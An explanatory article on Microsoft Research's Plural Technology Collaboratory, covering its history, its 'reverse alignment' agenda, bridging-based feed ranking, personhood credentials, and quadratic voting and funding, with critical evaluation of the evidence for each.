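# Microsoft Research's Plural Technology Collaboratory

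## What is the Plural Technology Collaboratory and what is it for?

The Plural Technology Collaboratory is a Microsoft Research group that designs and studies technology meant to help diverse communities cooperate and govern themselves. Its model is the digital democracy that Taiwan developed between 2014 and 2024. Its projects include digital proofs of identity, social media feeds, online consultations and software for religious communities. On its current web page, the group asks how free and diverse societies can flourish as AI spreads, and calls for research on that question at the same scale as the effort to build AI models.

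E. Glen Weyl, an economist, founded the group and leads its research. He received his doctorate in 2008 and co-wrote *Radical Markets*, a book of proposals for redesigning markets and voting. He also founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, co-founded and chairs the Plurality Institute, and co-founded the Faith, Family and Technology Network, according to his Microsoft Research staff page, *E. Glen Weyl*. All three organisations are now partners of the group, so their praise for it is not independent.

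### From Web3 to AI

Microsoft created the group's web page on 20 October 2022, going by the site data behind Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory* (2022). The group was then called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory, and its main interest then was Web3, the movement to rebuild online services on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. In the undated announcement *Introducing the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory*, Siddarth and Weyl complained of speculation and fraud in Web3 but hoped that responsible engineering could rescue the useful parts. They planned work on blockchains' environmental harm, identity, data structures that preserve privacy, the governance of large AI models, and ethics.

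They also based Microsoft's claim to the field on inventions by its researchers, including proof of work, the puzzle-solving method that Bitcoin later used. But Cynthia Dwork devised that method with Moni Naor in 1992, years before she joined Microsoft.

The new name came in March 2023. In *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory*, Weyl, Jain and colleagues (2023) called the change a relaunch and attributed it to generative AI models such as GPT-4. They expected deception to become easier and more convincing, and argued that society would have to adapt its organisations as fast as the models improved. October 2022 is still the better founding date, because they reused whole sentences from the older announcement and the home base and several partners stayed the same.

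Until at least November 2025, the group was part of Microsoft Research's Special Projects division. It is now part of the Catalyst Lab, which also works on AI memory, security software and cryptography (Microsoft Research, *Catalyst Lab*, 6 March 2026). Chris White, who came to Microsoft from DARPA, the US military's research agency, directs the lab. His staff page, Microsoft Research's *Chris White*, lists the Collaboratory among his group's lines of work.

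### People and partners

The group's size is hard to determine. Site data stored in June 2026 link 62 names to it, but this is not a headcount. Forty of the 62 appear as "guests", which seems to mean that they have no researcher profile at Microsoft Research, and many come from other Microsoft teams. Only five are also on the Catalyst Lab's staff list: Weyl, Karen Easterbrook, Kim Laine, Weishung Liu and Christian Paquin. The 62 names also don't include Divya Siddarth, who announced the group with Weyl, or Jason Entenmann, who signed the relaunch post.

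Signed work is a better guide to what the Collaboratory is for. Shrey Jain, Easterbrook and Weyl wrote a post, listed in Microsoft Research's *News & features*, on how generative models strain the ways people communicate. Kasia Sitkiewicz and Weyl wrote about communal open-source software with Petar Maymounkov of the company Protocol Labs. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, developed data dignity, the principle that people whose data creates value for AI should be paid for that data and have a say in how it is used.

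Besides Weyl's own three organisations, the current partners include two led by others: GETTING-Plurality, a Harvard research network under the political theorist Danielle Allen, and the Collective Intelligence Project. Even the Project overlaps with the Collaboratory's membership, as Siddarth listed both the Project and Microsoft Research as affiliations on a Harvard paper with Allen, Frankel and colleagues (2023). Some 2023 partners no longer appear on the page, including Protocol Labs, the accounting firm EY and the investment firm Haun Ventures.

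### Plurality and bridging

The group's guiding idea, plurality, is that technology should help people cooperate across social differences without erasing them. Plurality is also the title of a May 2024 book with Weyl as first author and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, as co-author. According to TIME, they had more than 100 online collaborators. They wrote the text publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and used their own software to govern the changes.

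In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang look for a path between two extremes, one of which they call techno-libertarianism. Siddarth and Weyl had described something close to it in Web3, where some enthusiasts hoped to replace central banks and even nation states with highly financialised systems. The other extreme is centralised AI governance, in which a few actors control powerful AI. In contrast to both, Weyl and Tang treat social difference as a resource. People who disagree know different things, and well-designed tools can let them act together on what they share.

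The clearest example of such a tool is bridging, which favours statements or posts that win approval from groups that usually disagree. Pol.is, a consultation program used in Taiwan, works this way. Participants vote on short statements, and the software clusters participants by how they voted, then picks out the statements that do well in every cluster.

This differs from a majority vote. Suppose one cluster has 100 people and the other has 40. Statement A is approved by 95 percent of the large cluster and 10 percent of the small one, for a total of 99 approvals. Statement B is approved by 65 percent of each, for a total of 91. A simple count ranks A first, but a bridging rule ranks B first because the small cluster rejects A.

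In the same case, a statement may do well in both clusters because it is vague, and a just complaint from the 40 will score badly if the 100 dislike it. The results also depend heavily on how the software draws the clusters. In his later work, Weyl responds by proposing to show the disagreements as well and give each side a fair hearing.

The book's main case is Taiwan, which leaves open whether its thesis holds elsewhere. Tang told TIME that the book's outlook had been "the dominant worldview" in Taiwan for a decade, and looked forward most to seeing whether it could grow in other places. Taiwan can show that the tools can work where this outlook already prevails, but it provides little evidence about whether they can create a willingness to cooperate where people lack it.

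### How the agenda changed

In 2023 Weyl and colleagues divided the group's work into five pillars. The current page lists a different set of five areas.

| Pillar of March 2023 | What it covered | On the current page |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability and provenance | Cryptographic checks on content and identity | Kept, within "Sociotechnical Grand Challenges" |
| Economy | Data dignity; digital tokens not meant for speculation | Data dignity is an area of its own; the tokens are gone |
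| Society | More flexible badges for educational achievement | Gone as a heading; education is one of the grand challenges |
| Politics and governance | Online deliberation; governance of shared software projects | Kept, as "Civic and democratic technology" |
| Organization of production | Storage and computing spread over many machines | Gone |
| (none) | | New: "Communal and organizational alignment", on AI that presents the views of communities |
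| (none) | | New: "Technology for Religious Empowerment" |

The work the group dropped was mostly inherited from Web3, such as tokens and networks of idle computers. Its newer work is about how AI answers people and about communities that technologists seldom study. The change began before the group moved to the Catalyst Lab. In November 2025 Microsoft Research listed three current projects for the group, on religion, social media and civic engagement.

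The group has also become more careful about credit. In November 2025 its page had a long list of plural technologies, the group's name for tools that support diverse communities and cooperation between them. According to the list's heading, partners had deployed these "in collaboration with Microsoft Researchers". The list included Community Notes, the system that lets users of the platform X add corrections to posts, and a project by the AI company Anthropic to draw on public opinion in training a model. The group did not explain what the Microsoft researchers had done in each case, and some of the links were wrong. The one for an exhibition at the Serpentine led to a page about Microsoft's cloud computing. The current page makes a claim that is easier to defend, that the members "study and support" civic technologies.

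### Reverse alignment

*What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, published in the magazine *Noema* on 21 July 2026, is the fullest statement of the group's current purpose. Weyl, Evans and White (2026) wrote it with the support of a coalition of 23 people from research, government, business and civil society. James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who also works at Google. White directs the Catalyst Lab, so the group's own management backs the essay.

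They start from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human values. Even a perfectly aligned system, they argue, can do harm, or much less good than it might, if courts, schools and workplaces are unprepared for it. They call the missing half "reverse alignment", which means adapting institutions, norms and skills so that society can use AI safely. Weyl had made the core of this argument in the 2023 relaunch post, but the scale is new, as is the comparison with industrialisation and electrification, each of which took decades of deliberate investment in new institutions.

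If society neglects the task, they predict three failures:

- "Productivity without prosperity": firms reorganise work faster than people can retrain, bargain or move, so the gains do not reach most of them.
- "Execution without verification": text, images and code become almost free to produce, while people's capacity to check them stays scarce.
- "Capacity without constraint": AI makes surveillance and enforcement cheap for governments and large organisations, and the safeguards do not keep up.

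To avert these, the paper calls for large, coordinated investment in twelve areas. The first three are identity, privacy and the provenance of content, where it relies on cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a person prove their age from a government ID without revealing anything else. The next two are payment for training data and cooperation between AI agents. The paper proposes that agents start with small exchanges and build up a record of trust, as people do. The next three are communal sensemaking (how a society forms a shared picture of events), democracy, and law and liberties. For law, it proposes permanent audit trails for government decisions made with AI, and public legal models that citizens could use to contest those decisions about as fast as they are made. The remaining areas are the workplace, research, education and the movement of workers into new jobs.

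The list partly reflects gaps in society and partly the group's own interests. The group has worked on identity, provenance, payment for data and democracy since 2023. Its page lists no project of its own on the courts or on retraining workers.

The weakest part of the case is the claim by Weyl and colleagues that for every dollar spent on making AI more capable, "a tiny fraction" goes to the institutions that must absorb it. They give no figure and do not define what they would count. The fraction may well be tiny if only programmes created for AI count, but it is not obviously tiny if public budgets for schools, courts and job training are included. Part of the spending would also be hard to measure. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, economists whom the essay cites, argue that official statistics miss much of what firms invest in reorganising themselves around a new technology.

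Weyl repeated the claim at a public discussion on 24 August 2026, where, according to RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment*, he called the social investments "minimal", again without giving a number. In its notice for the same event, RadicalxChange (2026) contrasted spending almost nothing on institutions with spending "billions" on aligning AI with human values. The essay instead compares spending on institutions with spending on AI capability, which is separate from spending on alignment research and much larger.

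RadicalxChange also cites a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise US total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by only 0.66 percent over a decade. The forecast is not evidence that unprepared institutions hold productivity down, because Acemoglu based it mainly on estimates of how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each.

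The historical argument is better, though the authors chose the cases for their success. They describe five:

- the reforms of the American Progressive Era, such as antitrust enforcement and a professional civil service
- the Bretton Woods conference, where 44 nations agreed on rules and institutions for the postwar economy
- ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the open way in which its builders set technical standards
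- India Stack, a set of public digital services for identity and payments
- Taiwan's digital democracy

Five successes can show that institutional reform sometimes accompanies a good outcome, but not that it causes one. That would require cases in which societies neglected their institutions and fared worse, and the paper examines none at similar length. Bretton Woods is also an odd fit, because it responded more to a depression and two world wars than to any technology.

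To their credit, Weyl and colleagues report the harms of India Stack, one of their chosen successes. It brought hundreds of millions of people into the banking system, and its identity programme, Aadhaar, covers more than 1.3 billion. But some of the poorest people have been denied food rations, pensions and welfare because Aadhaar checks failed, with low-caste, tribal and migrant communities hit hardest. They also concede that a central store of biometric data is a surveillance tool.

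The second concession concerns the method they recommend. They want coalitions across government, business and civil society, with staff on loan between them and funders who promise to buy products that do not yet exist. Similar coalitions formed around "smart cities" about a decade ago, and the authors admit that most struggled to deliver. They attribute this to experts who disagreed about what the problem was and became evangelists for their own solutions. They propose patience and more learning across differences. This is sensible, but a coalition with twelve grand challenges and a manifesto also risks becoming an evangelist for its own solutions.

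Early readers have been friendly and a little wary. *Reverse alignment*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the idea as plausible and partly familiar, and predicts that work on "building blocks of society" will be hard to get right. At the August discussion, participants in several groups independently asked how an AI agent that speaks for a person can stay faithful to what that person thinks, and nobody had a full answer. A minority doubted that the remedy should involve AI at all and preferred organising that needs no advanced computing, such as school-district-level campaigns for fairer electoral boundaries.

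## How would its redesign of social media feeds and AI answers work?

People reading a post in a social media feed usually cannot tell which communities have seen it and which accept it. The platform can estimate this, because it chooses posts based on the groups it infers people belong to, but it does not show users those inferences. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, see this as a basic fault of today's platforms. Users can mistake a view that is popular in one narrow community for something everyone believes, which feeds polarisation and misinformation.

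Weyl wrote the paper in February 2025 with Luke Thorburn of King's College London, Emillie de Keulenaar of the University of Groningen, Jacob Mchangama of Vanderbilt University, Siddarth and Tang. He is the only one of the six listed at Microsoft. The paper is now titled *Community by Design*, but its abstract still describes the same labels, payments and subsidies.

The redesign is based on common knowledge, an idea from philosophy and game theory. Common knowledge requires everyone in a group to believe something, know that the others believe it, and know that the others know. For example, people from around the world may all speak English but keep struggling in their own languages until they find out that the others speak it too. Weyl and colleagues accept that strict common knowledge is impossible and aim for an approximation.

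The redesign bases what a feed should contain on three rules from the Hutchins Commission's 1947 report on the duties of the American press: keep news apart from opinion, treat as news what a diverse society can agree on, and give divisive opinions a balanced hearing. The second rule becomes bridging, and the third becomes balancing, which means giving each side of a divided community a fair share of attention and labelling the division.

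### Social provenance labels

Every post would carry at least one label of social provenance, which tells users which of their communities widely accept the post and which dispute it. The label could be a short phrase, such as "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating", or an icon, such as a flag with a handshake. A Republican might see two labels on a post that Republicans agree on but Americans as a whole do not. Clicking "debating" would open a page with the sides of the argument, leading posts from each, and a summary by a language model.

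To produce these labels, the platform needs data on what people dislike as well as what they like, so it would add a thumbs-down button or infer disapproval from comments. It also has to sort users into communities, using the groups they join, the people they follow and the posts they react to. In the paper's model, every overlap between communities is also a community, such as Sikhs in Boston. Someone who belongs to ten communities could belong to as many as 1,023 counting all the overlaps, though most of these would never become active.

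The labels are the most persuasive part of the proposal, because a platform could add them without changing its ranking or affecting its income. But if the software gets a community's boundaries wrong, a label such as "Americans agree on" would spread the same false consensus that the proposal is meant to correct, with the platform's endorsement. Weyl and colleagues list the accuracy of community detection at scale among their open questions.

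### The ranking rule

Each post *m* gets a score in each community *c*:

$$\psi(m;c)=\iota(m;c)\times\max\{\beta(m;c),\ \delta(m;c)\}$$

Here ι is the community's interest in the post. The bridging score β measures how well the post does across the community's main subgroups, and the divisiveness score δ measures how strongly the post belongs to one side. The paper leaves the exact bridging measure open and calls the one in Pol.is, which multiplies support across groups, "largely ad hoc".

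The platform then shares out the attention of a user *p* among posts in proportion to

$$\lambda(p)\,\psi(m;p)+\sum_{c}d(c;p)\,\lambda(c)\,\psi(m;c)$$

The sum is over the user's communities, where *d* is the user's devotion to a community and λ is the weight that community has bought. The first term, which is the user's own, treats a person as a small society whose parts may disagree, as when someone belongs to both a conservative religious group and a progressive political one. It favours posts that bridge that conflict or lay it out.

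For example, a user might have a devotion of 0.5 to each of two communities, A and B. Both communities have a weight of 1, the user's own term is zero, and there are only two posts.

| Post | Interest | Larger of β and δ in A | Larger of β and δ in B | Score in A | Score in B | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

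Post X gets 0.30 out of 0.57, or 53 percent, of the user's attention. If the platform ranked by interest alone, X would get 36 percent. If B's weight doubled, X would rise to 58 percent, because X does well in B.

X's 0.8 in B could be a bridging score or a divisiveness score. The table doesn't show which, but the result is the same either way. The rule also multiplies the larger score by interest, so a divisive post can outrank a less interesting bridging post. A divisive post with interest 0.9 and divisiveness 0.8 scores 0.72, while a bridging post with interest 0.5 and bridging 0.8 scores 0.40. Anger holds attention well, so a feed built on this rule could still contain a lot of it.

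The proposed safeguard pairs each divisive post, where possible, with opposing posts that are similarly divisive. But the ranking rule does not account for this pairing. If the two sides' posts are equally divisive and one side's posts draw three times as much interest, they also get three times as much attention. Balance then depends on the labels and on users following the link to the other side.

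Weyl and colleagues expect the system to reduce polarisation and help people act together, but they call it speculative and untested, and say they have not formally demonstrated any property of the mechanism. They also warn that a stronger social fabric can serve bad ends, citing evidence that the Nazi party consolidated power fastest in parts of Weimar Germany with more social capital.

### Who pays, and who speaks for a community

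Today's platforms mostly sell advertisers access to individuals. Under the proposal, communities and subscribers would pay to raise their own weight. A company might pay for posts that connect its divisions, or a religious organisation for posts its members have in common. For each view, these sponsors would pay the platform and the people who make the posts. A community that does not want to pay could instead accept advertisements aimed at the community as a whole and approved by its administrator.

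Attention is limited, so when one community gains reach, another loses it. If A responds to B by doubling its own weight, X falls back to 53 percent. Two communities could bid against each other like this without either gaining reach. The user could undo B's purchase by shifting devotion to two thirds for A and one third for B, but according to the paper, only a small minority of people use the more demanding controls on current platforms.

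Richer communities can therefore buy reach. To offset this, the paper proposes that the platform subsidize poor and newly forming communities until they can pay, much as the maker of an operating system helps developers before it has many customers. This makes commercial sense for groups that will probably have money later, but it gives a platform little reason to help a community that will stay poor. The paper gives no rule for how large the subsidy should be.

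The redesign also raises a legal problem. Some countries require platforms to distinguish advertisements from ordinary posts, but many posts would be hard to classify, since they would appear partly because a community had paid for them. Weyl and colleagues say platforms should disclose the payments.

Each community's account also needs an administrator. A community becomes active once the software has detected it and the platform has accepted an administrator as its legitimate representative, but it has little effect unless enough members opt in. The suggested administrator for a city or country is the government office responsible for communications. A cryptocurrency may have several rival leaders. A movement like #MeToo has no natural representative, so its community would wait in a register until someone claimed it. Members could vote an administrator out, but the threshold would be high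 enough to deter passing complaints and pressure campaigns. People might have to prove that they are real, for example with a personhood credential, before getting any initial standing in a community.

A community's administrator would control its weight and its advertising, but not its bridging and divisiveness scores, which come from members' reactions. The proposal deliberately does not require communities to be democratic, so a ministry in an authoritarian country could decide how prominent "national" posts are in its citizens' feeds.

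### What the nearest experiments found

Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, is the best-known use of bridging on a live platform. X first chose which notes to show by majority rule. Contributors split into camps much like those in social media friendship networks, which left the system open to partisan coordination, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X then switched to a bridging algorithm, which uses past ratings to estimate a position for each contributor and each note. The algorithm gives more weight to approval from people who have disagreed before. In effect, it estimates how helpful a note is after removing partisan support.

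Meta has modelled its own system on X's, so bridging can run on large platforms. But it is slow, partly because votes take time to come in, and notes often appear after much of a post's audience has already seen it. As *Community Notes* (2025) points out, bridging also does nothing about bias by omission, because the algorithm can only choose among the notes that people write.

Community Notes is only narrow evidence for the feed proposal. It selects corrections rather than whole feeds, and it places everyone on a single political spectrum, while the proposal needs many overlapping communities. It also has no balancing, because it doesn't show notes that only one side finds helpful.

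A browser-extension experiment comes closer because it changed whole feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which Thorburn also co-authored, studied 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election, the extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts in a feed and sent them to a server that could reorder, remove or add posts. The researchers randomly assigned people to an unchanged feed or to one of five rankings.

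| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation index |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
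| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, enough to reverse about two and a half years of the gap's long-term rise in the US. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party. General trust in others rose by 1.7 points, but support for political violence, empathy across parties and knowledge of the news did not change measurably.

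Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They rated their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. These effects are small, but Stray and colleagues measured them over months of ordinary use, and earlier experiments with Facebook and Instagram feeds had found no effect on polarisation.

The result for Diverse Approval matters most for the Collaboratory because that ranking is the closest of the five to bridging as Weyl means it. A language model chose political posts that it predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. The two rankings with "bridging" in their names judged a post's tone, not who approved of it. Diverse Approval had no significant effect on polarisation on its own, and it was the only ranking that reduced time on X. The result is only weak evidence against bridging because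 the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart, as the team says in Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

Neither Community Notes nor the experiment included social provenance labels, paid weights or community representatives. The experiment was also poorly suited to testing the theory behind the proposal, because common knowledge requires people to know why a post is in their feed and that others in their community see it too. Participants did not know which ranking they had, and nobody changed their friends' feeds to match. Weyl and colleagues suggest a better test, in which a platform tries different labels on its users and checks whether people's beliefs about other groups' opinions become more accurate.

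### The GreenEarth prototype

Bluesky suits such a test because its open protocol lets outsiders build feeds for it. Several members of the experiment's team are building GreenEarth, open-source recommendation software for that protocol. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users of Bluesky and related apps will be able to choose from many feeds or create their own.

Tang describes a version in which users tell a language model how they prefer to think about an issue. On the environment, one person might choose the biblical idea of caring for creation and another climate justice. The system would then look for what connects the two and rank posts to bridge them. Tang hopes a good working alternative will also let policymakers demand the same from X and other large platforms.

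Microsoft Research says the group is prototyping the feed design with an open-source collaboration, which is running pilots on several platforms. This is probably GreenEarth, though the statement doesn't name the project or the platforms. If so, GreenEarth is a joint effort that the Collaboratory supports, not a Microsoft product. None of these accounts includes user numbers or results, or describes the software as letting communities pay for weight.

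### Communal alignment

Communal alignment applies the same thinking to AI answers. A model would present the views of the communities a user belongs to, including where they agree and differ. For instance, a Catholic nurse who asks about assisted dying might get the main positions among Catholics and among nurses, and where those positions overlap.

The feed paper contains an early outline of this but doesn't describe a working system. A language model would summarise a community's main arguments on a topic, the premises behind them, and how they compare with another community's. Weyl and colleagues also want models to find unnoticed agreement between communities while remaining subordinate to the communities' own standards. Because models can produce false claims, they call for rigorous checks of a model's descriptions of a community, using other models or methods.

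Independent researchers have tested whether models can predict a community's views well enough for this. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 test items from 6,919 Reddit communities. In the main task, a model reads a community's profile and a post, then picks which of about four replies the community preferred, as measured by its votes. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40 percent of the time, compared with roughly 25 percent for guessing. Models did worse at predicting how opinion divides within a community, and the best model on that task identified the most popular reply 35 percent of the time.

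Some models were much better at recognising a community than at predicting its preferences. GPT-4o identified which community a pattern of votes came from in 84 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first at writing replies in a community's style but near the bottom at picking the reply the community preferred. This is worrying for communal alignment because a user could get an answer that sounds like their community but misstates its views. However, other language models scored the style, and a limit on answer length may have cut off R1's reasoning.

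The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. Reddit votes are also only a rough guide to what a community values, since a joke can get more votes than a serious reply. The models were less accurate for small communities, which probably include many of the emerging groups that the feed paper's design is most meant to help. Models also did better when Lin and Wei gave them a community's conversations instead of a summary, so small communities may have to supply their own material if they want AI to represent them well.

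## How would its systems for identity, voting and paying for data work?

Someone who pretends to be a thousand people can cheat any system that distributes votes, money or attention by counting people. AI makes this easy, because a model can write the posts, make the profile photos and solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The group's work on voting therefore depends on its work on identity.

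### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person, without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for it. The Collaboratory can claim only part of the credit, since the paper has 32 authors and the first two listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Shrey Jain of Microsoft and Siddarth, who both helped launch the Collaboratory, are also authors, but Weyl is not.

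The system would work like this:

1. A person applies to an issuer, such as a state that offers a credential to everyone with a tax number.
2. The issuer checks that the applicant is real and has not had a credential from it before. The check relies on something offline, such as a passport or a visit in person, which AI cannot fake convincingly.
3. The person stores the credential on a phone.
4. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that the user holds a valid credential and has not yet used it on this site. The website learns nothing else.

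The website also has to recognise people who come back. In one common design, the credential contains a secret number, and the phone scrambles it together with the site's name to make a pseudonym. A person always gets the same pseudonym on that site, so a banned user cannot return as someone new. They get a different pseudonym on another site, and nobody can match the two, even if the issuer and both sites pool their records.

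Each person can get one credential from each issuer. If a forum accepts four issuers, a determined troll can open at most four accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this weakness because a single issuer for everyone would limit accounts more strictly but hold too much power.

The most serious objection is that a system built on government IDs would shut many people out at first. About 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees in particular struggle to get or keep a credential. A hostile government could also withhold credentials from dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create extra ones for its own use. Adler and colleagues suggest outside audits, minimal record-keeping and a choice of issuers. But that choice would help little unless websites accepted several issuers, and each website would decide that for itself.

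A credential also cannot show who is using an account a week after it was verified. People could sell or lend their credentials, or hand a verified account to an AI. Issuers can make credentials expire to discourage this, but people without stable identity documents could then lose access each time they have to renew.

### Proof of membership, and messages that stay in context

Even a perfect personhood credential shows only that a stranger is human. Before people speak freely or share a decision with her, they often also need to know whether she is a nurse, lives in the town, or is the colleague she says she is.

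*Plural Publics* (Jain, Siddarth and Weyl, 2023) had already proposed a richer system that would let people prove cryptographically that they share a background with others, such as membership of a group or knowledge of a secret. Because a thief can steal or forge one certificate, the system would rely on many overlapping ones. For example, a hospital, a union and three colleagues might each vouch for a nurse, and an impostor would have to steal or forge all five certificates. The colleagues could also help her recover her account if she lost her key.

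Under this approach, someone new to a country may have nobody to vouch for them. Each extra membership a person reveals also narrows down who they are, so a nurse who proves that she is a Sikh, lives in Boston and plays in a certain orchestra has more or less identified herself.

The wider aim of the proofs is to keep messages in the setting they were meant for. Jain and colleagues call a channel a "public" if the people in it can be confident of the context they share. Following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, they argue that much of what people call privacy is a concern that words will leave the context that gave them meaning. They also argue that authoritarian governments can tolerate private individuals but are more afraid of groups that coordinate out of the state's sight.

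One of their tools is the deniable message, which carries a signature that convinces only the intended recipient. She cannot prove to anyone else that the sender wrote the message, because she could have made the same signature herself. As fakes multiply and people stop trusting unverified text, they would be less likely to believe a leaked copy. That would protect dissidents, but also managers who wrote something damning. Jain and colleagues admit that criminal organisations could use such tools, and that the tools may backfire on people with less technical skill. They present the tools as a research agenda and report no test.

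*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), which Jain wrote with Hitzig and Pamela Mishkin, develops the idea into a framework that ties authenticity to privacy. People need to be able to identify the context of a message and to protect that context. According to the paper, low confidence also spreads, so people who have heard convincing voice clones may start to doubt ordinary phone calls.

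### Quadratic voting

Under quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on one question uses *n* squared credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast ten votes on one question or five votes on each of four questions.

The square follows from what the rule is for, which is to make votes measure how much people care. Suppose a proposal is worth *u* to a voter, and each extra vote has the same small chance *p* of changing the result. Each vote is then worth *pu* to her, and she buys votes until the next one would cost more than that. A voter who cares twice as much should stop at twice as many votes. So the price of the next vote has to rise in proportion to the number she already has, and adding up those rising prices gives a square:

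$$C'(n)=2kn \quad\Rightarrow\quad C(n)=kn^2, \qquad n^*=\frac{pu}{2k}$$

The constant *k* only sets the scale. When *k* = 1, *n* votes cost *n* squared. If every vote cost the same, the richest and most eager voters would buy as many as they could afford.

If three people would each gain 2 from a plan and a fourth would lose 9, a majority vote passes it three to one, although it leaves the group worse off overall. Under quadratic voting, the three each cast votes in proportion to 2 and the fourth in proportion to 9, so the plan fails 9 to 6. This works well if people pay for votes with money they value equally. But if they get equal budgets of credits instead, their votes show only how much each person cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot.

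### Quadratic funding, and how to cheat it

In 2019 Weyl, Hitzig and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied the same reasoning to gifts for public goods such as free software. If person *i* gives *c*, the project receives

$$F=\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project gets the square of that, $10,000. A sponsor has to provide the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, so the sponsor adds nothing.

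If donors are selfish, the rule funds a project at the level that is best for the whole group. Each donor gives until the benefit to them of one more dollar of funding equals their share of the summed square roots of all donations. Those shares add up to one, so the last dollar of funding brings the group one dollar of benefit.

The formula also rewards anyone who can pose as many people. A person with $100 and 100 fake accounts can give $1 from each and collect $10,000 for their own project. Voting has the same weakness, since 100 credits buy ten votes from one account but 100 votes when spread over 100 accounts. Personhood credentials would stop most of the fake accounts, but not 100 real friends who agree to give $1 each.

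Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding overfunds projects as soon as donors care about one another, even if nobody plans it. A donor who gives partly for a friend's sake counts a benefit that the friend has already counted. When projects compete for a fixed pot, a large group whose members care about one another takes money from smaller groups.

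Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who ran funding rounds at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018. Six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. One called it a "popularity contest" in which donors pick the names they can remember.

### Discounting votes from friends

Their replacement, connection-oriented quadratic funding, rewards agreement between groups instead of agreement between individuals. For each pair of groups, the software adds up what members of the first group who aren't in the second gave to a project, and what members of the second who aren't in the first gave. It then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The subsidy is twice the sum of these square roots. If someone belongs to several groups, the software splits their gift between those groups.

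The effect is drastic. The table shows the subsidy for a project to which 100 people each give $1, if everyone belongs to exactly one group. These are the amounts before the platform scales them to fit the funds available.

| How the 100 donors are grouped | Subsidy under the new rule | Subsidy under ordinary quadratic funding |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 100 | $0 | $9,900 |
| Two groups of 50 | $100 | $9,900 |
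| Ten groups of 10 | $900 | $9,900 |
| 100 groups of one | $9,900 | $9,900 |

The results depend on who defines the groups. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it counted two people as connected if they gave to the same project. One volunteer pointed out that if many donors independently conclude that the same few projects are the best, the software treats them as a clique and discounts them. A patient cheat could also have each fake account give a little to different projects so that the accounts look unconnected.

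All eight volunteers still thought that the new rule shared out money better. Half of them worried that it gave people less reason to take part, because a gift no longer guaranteed a bigger subsidy. Between late 2023 and the time of the paper, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds, and 32 used the new rule or a blend of the two. They gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. (The paper's headline adoption rate of 89 percent matches the share of the money. The share of rounds is 84 percent.)

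Unlike most of the group's ideas, this rule has been used with real money. But the people who designed it also evaluated it, and eight interviews are not enough evidence that better projects won. In their simulations, the new rule produced at least as much total benefit as the old one. However, the simulations had 25 donors, a single project and an unlimited pot, so they left out the competition for money that caused the trouble at Gitcoin.

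### Governing the *Plurality* book

The group tried to apply its own voting rules to Weyl and Tang's book using Gov4Git, software that Microsoft Research built with Protocol Labs and that was later renamed GitRules. It keeps a community's accounts and votes in git, the system programmers use to track changes to files, so a project can run elections without a blockchain. In *Gov4git*, Weyl, Sitkiewicz and Maymounkov announced the book as the software's pilot and promised to gradually hand control of the text to the people who helped write it.

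Only holders of "plural credits" could vote. The usual way to earn credits was to submit a change that the community accepted, and nobody could sell or transfer them. According to the Plurality project's wiki of March 2024, members were to use them for two kinds of decision:

- **Which work to do first.** Members put credits behind tasks, and sponsors topped these up by a version of quadratic funding. Whoever completed a task received a bounty that depended on its priority.
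- **Which changes to accept.** Members voted for or against each proposed change, normally for a week, and *v* votes cost *kv*² credits.

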